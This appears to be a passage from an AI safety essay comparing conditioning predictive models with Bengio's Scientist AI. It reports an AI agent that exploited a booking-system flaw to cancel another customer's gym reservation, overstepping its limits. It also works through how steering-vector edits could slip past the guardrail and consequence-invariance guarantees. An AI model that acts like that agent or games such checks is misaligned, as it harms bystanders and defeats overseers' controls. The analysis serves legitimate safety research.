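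Conditioning on an excellent paper works in Hubinger and colleagues' plan because the model infers a capable author and predicts what that author would write. An edit that made the model represent the paper as excellent without changing its estimate of who wrote it would be useless for the plan, because the model wouldn't be expected to predict better research. An edit that did change that estimate could bring back the risk of the model predicting what a hostile AI would write. Users can at least ask how improbable a typed condition is, but a steering vector for "excellent research" doesn't come with a stated condition for them to assess.

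### Interventions that the plan could use

Interventions could be good at removing the hostile AI because of the same property that makes them bad at eliciting research. Hubinger and colleagues write that they would be "particularly excited" by tools for intervening directly in a model's understanding of the world. With such tools, a user could remove other AIs from the predicted world, or change its history, without giving the model an observation that an AI might have faked. In the example above, setting the probability of a hostile AI to zero would leave only human authors, however improbable human authorship was.

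They do not consider these tools necessary, and they list the effect of fixing a model's internal states among their open problems. Steering vectors are much cruder than the tools they hope for. A vector that separates texts written by people from texts written by AIs might only make the model write in a more human style while still predicting an AI's ideas.

One way of changing a model does amount to supplying evidence, at least in theory. Developers often train language models to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p is the original model, r(y) is the reward for output y and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

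q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This is a tilt, and Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof by Korbak and others that it is also a Bayesian update, in which r(y)/β is the logarithm of the probability of the evidence given y. They suggest setting r(y) to the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that the output has some desired property. If a reviewer gives one draft a 90% chance of being sound and another 30%, then with β = 1 the probability of the first draft relative to the second triples. Learning that a draft had passed that reviewer's check would have the same effect.

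Any tilt of a model's forecasts has the same mathematical form as an update on evidence, but a steering vector doesn't correspond to an actual observation. Even when a model is trained with a reward, it can be hard to know what evidence the reward is equivalent to. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model rewarded for images that people find beautiful might learn to predict a more beautiful world, or to predict the work of somebody who wants to flatter the judges. Hubinger and colleagues also consider it an open question whether models trained this way are still predictors or have become agents with their own goals.

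When Hubinger and colleagues published their argument on a forum, a reader objected that describing language models in terms of hidden causes and backward inference was an extremely strong claim. The reply was that a real model probably contains neither in a literal form, and that both ideas are only aids to thinking about what a predictor might do. This matters more for edits than for prompts, because an engineer who wants to set one hidden cause has to find it inside the model, while a prompt only has to produce the right output.

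### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent a predictor from acquiring preferences. In their design, called *Scientist AI*, a Predictor assigns probabilities to statements written in ordinary language. A separate *scaffold*, made of code that people can inspect, queries the Predictor and determines what to release or do.

Before training, software rewrites most sources as records of who claimed what. "The bridge is on schedule" might become "the contractor's newsletter of 3 March stated that the bridge is on schedule". The Predictor has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the bridge really is on schedule. This is meant to let the model learn from people's claims and goals without imitating them.

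The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and its data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this target and its answers don't depend on the effects of giving them. Such a predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor. To keep the Predictor from developing preferences, they require *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing rewards or selects a Predictor because of what happens when people use its forecasts. This also rules out choosing between saved versions of the model by how well their forecasts turned out in use. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

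They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that, even behind a safety check, using the Predictor would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The limit is

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we group all possible Predictors by their training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

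The proof takes one line if C is finite, so the argument depends on whether R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many mistakes in the same direction. To harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, for example, a Predictor might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, since the mistakes need not be independent. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards the harmful pattern.

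They acknowledge that neither number can be calculated in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or harm from several Predictors interacting. It measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data don't reveal.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of data gives a predictor no reward for making the world more predictable, in response to a common objection that it might try to do so. They also offer a partial solution to the problem that a model's answers may not reflect what it represents internally. A component proposes reasons in plain language, and the Predictor must estimate their probabilities and combine these into its answer. During training, reasons that do not support the answer make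 the score worse. The researchers concede that beliefs the model can't put into words could still escape this check.

### Why an edit falls outside the guarantee

Bengio and colleagues do not discuss edits to the Predictor's internal states, so the argument here is an inference from their assumptions. The theorem limits how often training will produce a dangerous Predictor. If an engineer later adds a steering vector, the edited model is no longer the one that training produced, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

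The reasons for expecting C and R to be small may also fail. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 vectors and keeps the one whose forecasts lead to the most profitable decisions. Consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of selection, but here it happens at a later stage. R is expected to be small because harmful mistakes would have to line up by accident, but a single vector can push thousands of forecasts in the same direction. A vector that lowers every estimate of harm to chatbot users could produce all 10,000 bad approvals at once.

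Bengio and colleagues have an example that shows what an edit could break. A counter moves one step left or right each turn. As long as the Predictor's published probability of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability, so any forecast in that range is correct. Consequence-invariance requires the probabilities of a step to the right from positions 5 and −5 to add up to 100%, and likewise for every such pair. The Predictor therefore can't draw the counter toward position 10 from both sides. (It could still draw the counter toward zero, which the rule does not prevent.)

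Suppose the Predictor gives 50% everywhere and an engineer adds 1 to the log-odds of a step to the right. The forecast becomes 73%, so the counter moves right 73% of the time. After 100 turns it is on average 46 places to the right of its start. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so no amount of checking them against outcomes would reveal an error. But the probabilities of a step to the right from positions 5 and −5 now add up to 146%, up from 100%, so the edited Predictor is no longer consequence-invariant.

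Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt their assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. A fixed edit breaks this argument too, because if the unedited forecast approaches a correct 70%, adding 1 to its log-odds makes it approach 86%.

An edit that the guarantee doesn't cover is not necessarily harmful. Some edits have made language models better calibrated, and an edit could bring a Predictor closer to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose between versions of a model by their accuracy on the fixed training data, and an engineer who chose an edit by the same standard would respect the purpose of that rule. For the theorem to cover the edited model, though, the engineer would have to treat the edit as a last step of training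 and show that the assumptions still hold.

### What the guardrail would catch

Scientist AI's safety check is called the *guardrail*. Before releasing a forecast, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold, α. The scaffold can check an action the same way, by comparing it with a cautious alternative. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a software patch that might repair a weakness but interrupt an essential service.

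Suppose the Predictor gives a 2% chance of an interruption with the patch and 1% without it. The difference in log-odds is 0.70, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 blocks the patch. The table shows what happens under different edits and compares the guardrail with a simpler rule that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm.

| Edit | Harm with patch | Harm without patch | Difference in log-odds | Guardrail | Simple 1% rule |
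| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.70 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Lowers both by 1 | 0.75% | 0.37% | 0.70 | Blocks | Allows |
| Lowers only "with patch" by 1 | 0.75% | 1.0% | −0.30 | Allows | Allows |
| Raises only "without patch" by 1 | 2.0% | 2.7% | −0.30 | Allows | Blocks |

An edit that adds the same constant to both log-odds can change the simple rule's decision but not the guardrail's, because the constant cancels out there. However, only the guardrail is vulnerable to an edit that makes inaction look dangerous. A cautious scaffold could apply both rules and block the patch if it fails either one, which would stop every edit in the table except the third.

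The cancellation is fragile because an edit that looks uniform inside the model may affect the two answers differently. Suppose the patch has a 0.4% chance of causing an interruption if a backup server works and a 3.6% chance if it doesn't. Without the patch, the chance of an interruption is 1% either way. If the backup has a 50% chance of working, the risk with the patch is 2%, as before. If an edit then adds 1 to the log-odds that the backup works, the estimated risk with the patch falls to 1.3%, while the risk without it stays at 1%. The difference in log-odds between the two risks drops to 0.23, so the guardrail allows the patch, even though the edit didn't directly change how the model answers the question about harm.

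The guardrail also checks only for the harm its designers specified. If that harm is a bridge collapse, an edit that raises the on-time figure from 70% to 85% will pass, even if it costs the road contractor a lot of money. Bengio and colleagues note that many releases, each below the threshold, might together raise the risk too far, so designers must check the whole sequence separately.

In the version of the system the theorem covers, the same Predictor supplies both the forecast and the estimates of harm, so one edit could affect both. An operator could run the guardrail on an unedited copy, which would still give 2% and 1% for the patch. Lu and Bengio recommend similar independence for the whole system, adding separate verifiers and a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent cannot influence the monitor.

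### Where should the preferences be?

Both plans let preferences guide actions but keep them out of the forecasts. In Hubinger and colleagues' plan, people decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. In Scientist AI, the scaffold pursues goals under written rules. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if developers could specify which outcomes were desirable, they could reward predictions for bringing those outcomes about, but would then essentially be building an agent.

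The contractor from the earlier example can earn a guaranteed $60,000 or wait for a 50% chance of $100,000 from the bridge job. The city wants the contractor to wait, and either of two changes would achieve that. It could edit the forecast to 73%, which makes waiting look worth $73,000. Or it could leave the forecast alone and offer a $25,000 bonus if the bridge opens on time, which makes waiting really worth $62,500.

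An insurer then offers the contractor a policy that costs $4,000 and pays $10,000 if the bridge is late. With the honest forecast, the policy is worth $5,000, so the contractor buys it. With the edited forecast, it seems to be worth only $2,700, so the contractor turns it down and is $1,000 worse off on average. The edit affected every choice that used the forecast, although the city wanted to influence only one. The bonus changed only that choice, at an average cost to the city of $12,500.

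Keeping preferences in the planner creates its own problem, because somebody has to write them down. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian user who asked an AI agent to move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. An honest predictor would not have prevented this, because it would have correctly forecast that the cancellation would move the user up to third place, as he had asked. A planner would judge the plan to be bad only if it also counted the harm to the other customer. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their guardrail, and admit that defining harm robustly enough to withstand a determined search for loopholes might amount to solving the whole alignment problem.

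A planner with good preferences can still go wrong if it searches hard for plans that exploit the predictor's mistakes. It also needs a forecast for every plan it considers, which may take a lot of computation. Reward guidance in a diffusion planner avoids some of this work by pushing the plan toward a high score while the model generates it. When one language model writes both the forecast and the plan, editing the predictor can be the only practical option because there is no separate planner to hold the preferences.

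An operator can keep some of these advantages by editing only the model that proposes plans, not the one that judges them. Scientist AI allows for this, since its scaffold may take suggestions from an untrusted agent and have the guardrail check them. A city could steer one copy of a model toward ambitious building schedules, then ask an unedited copy how likely each schedule is to succeed. This requires running two models, and the unedited copy keeps any errors it had. To correct those errors with an edit, the city can choose one by how accurately the edited model forecasts past bridges, then repeat the swap test before relying on the new forecasts.
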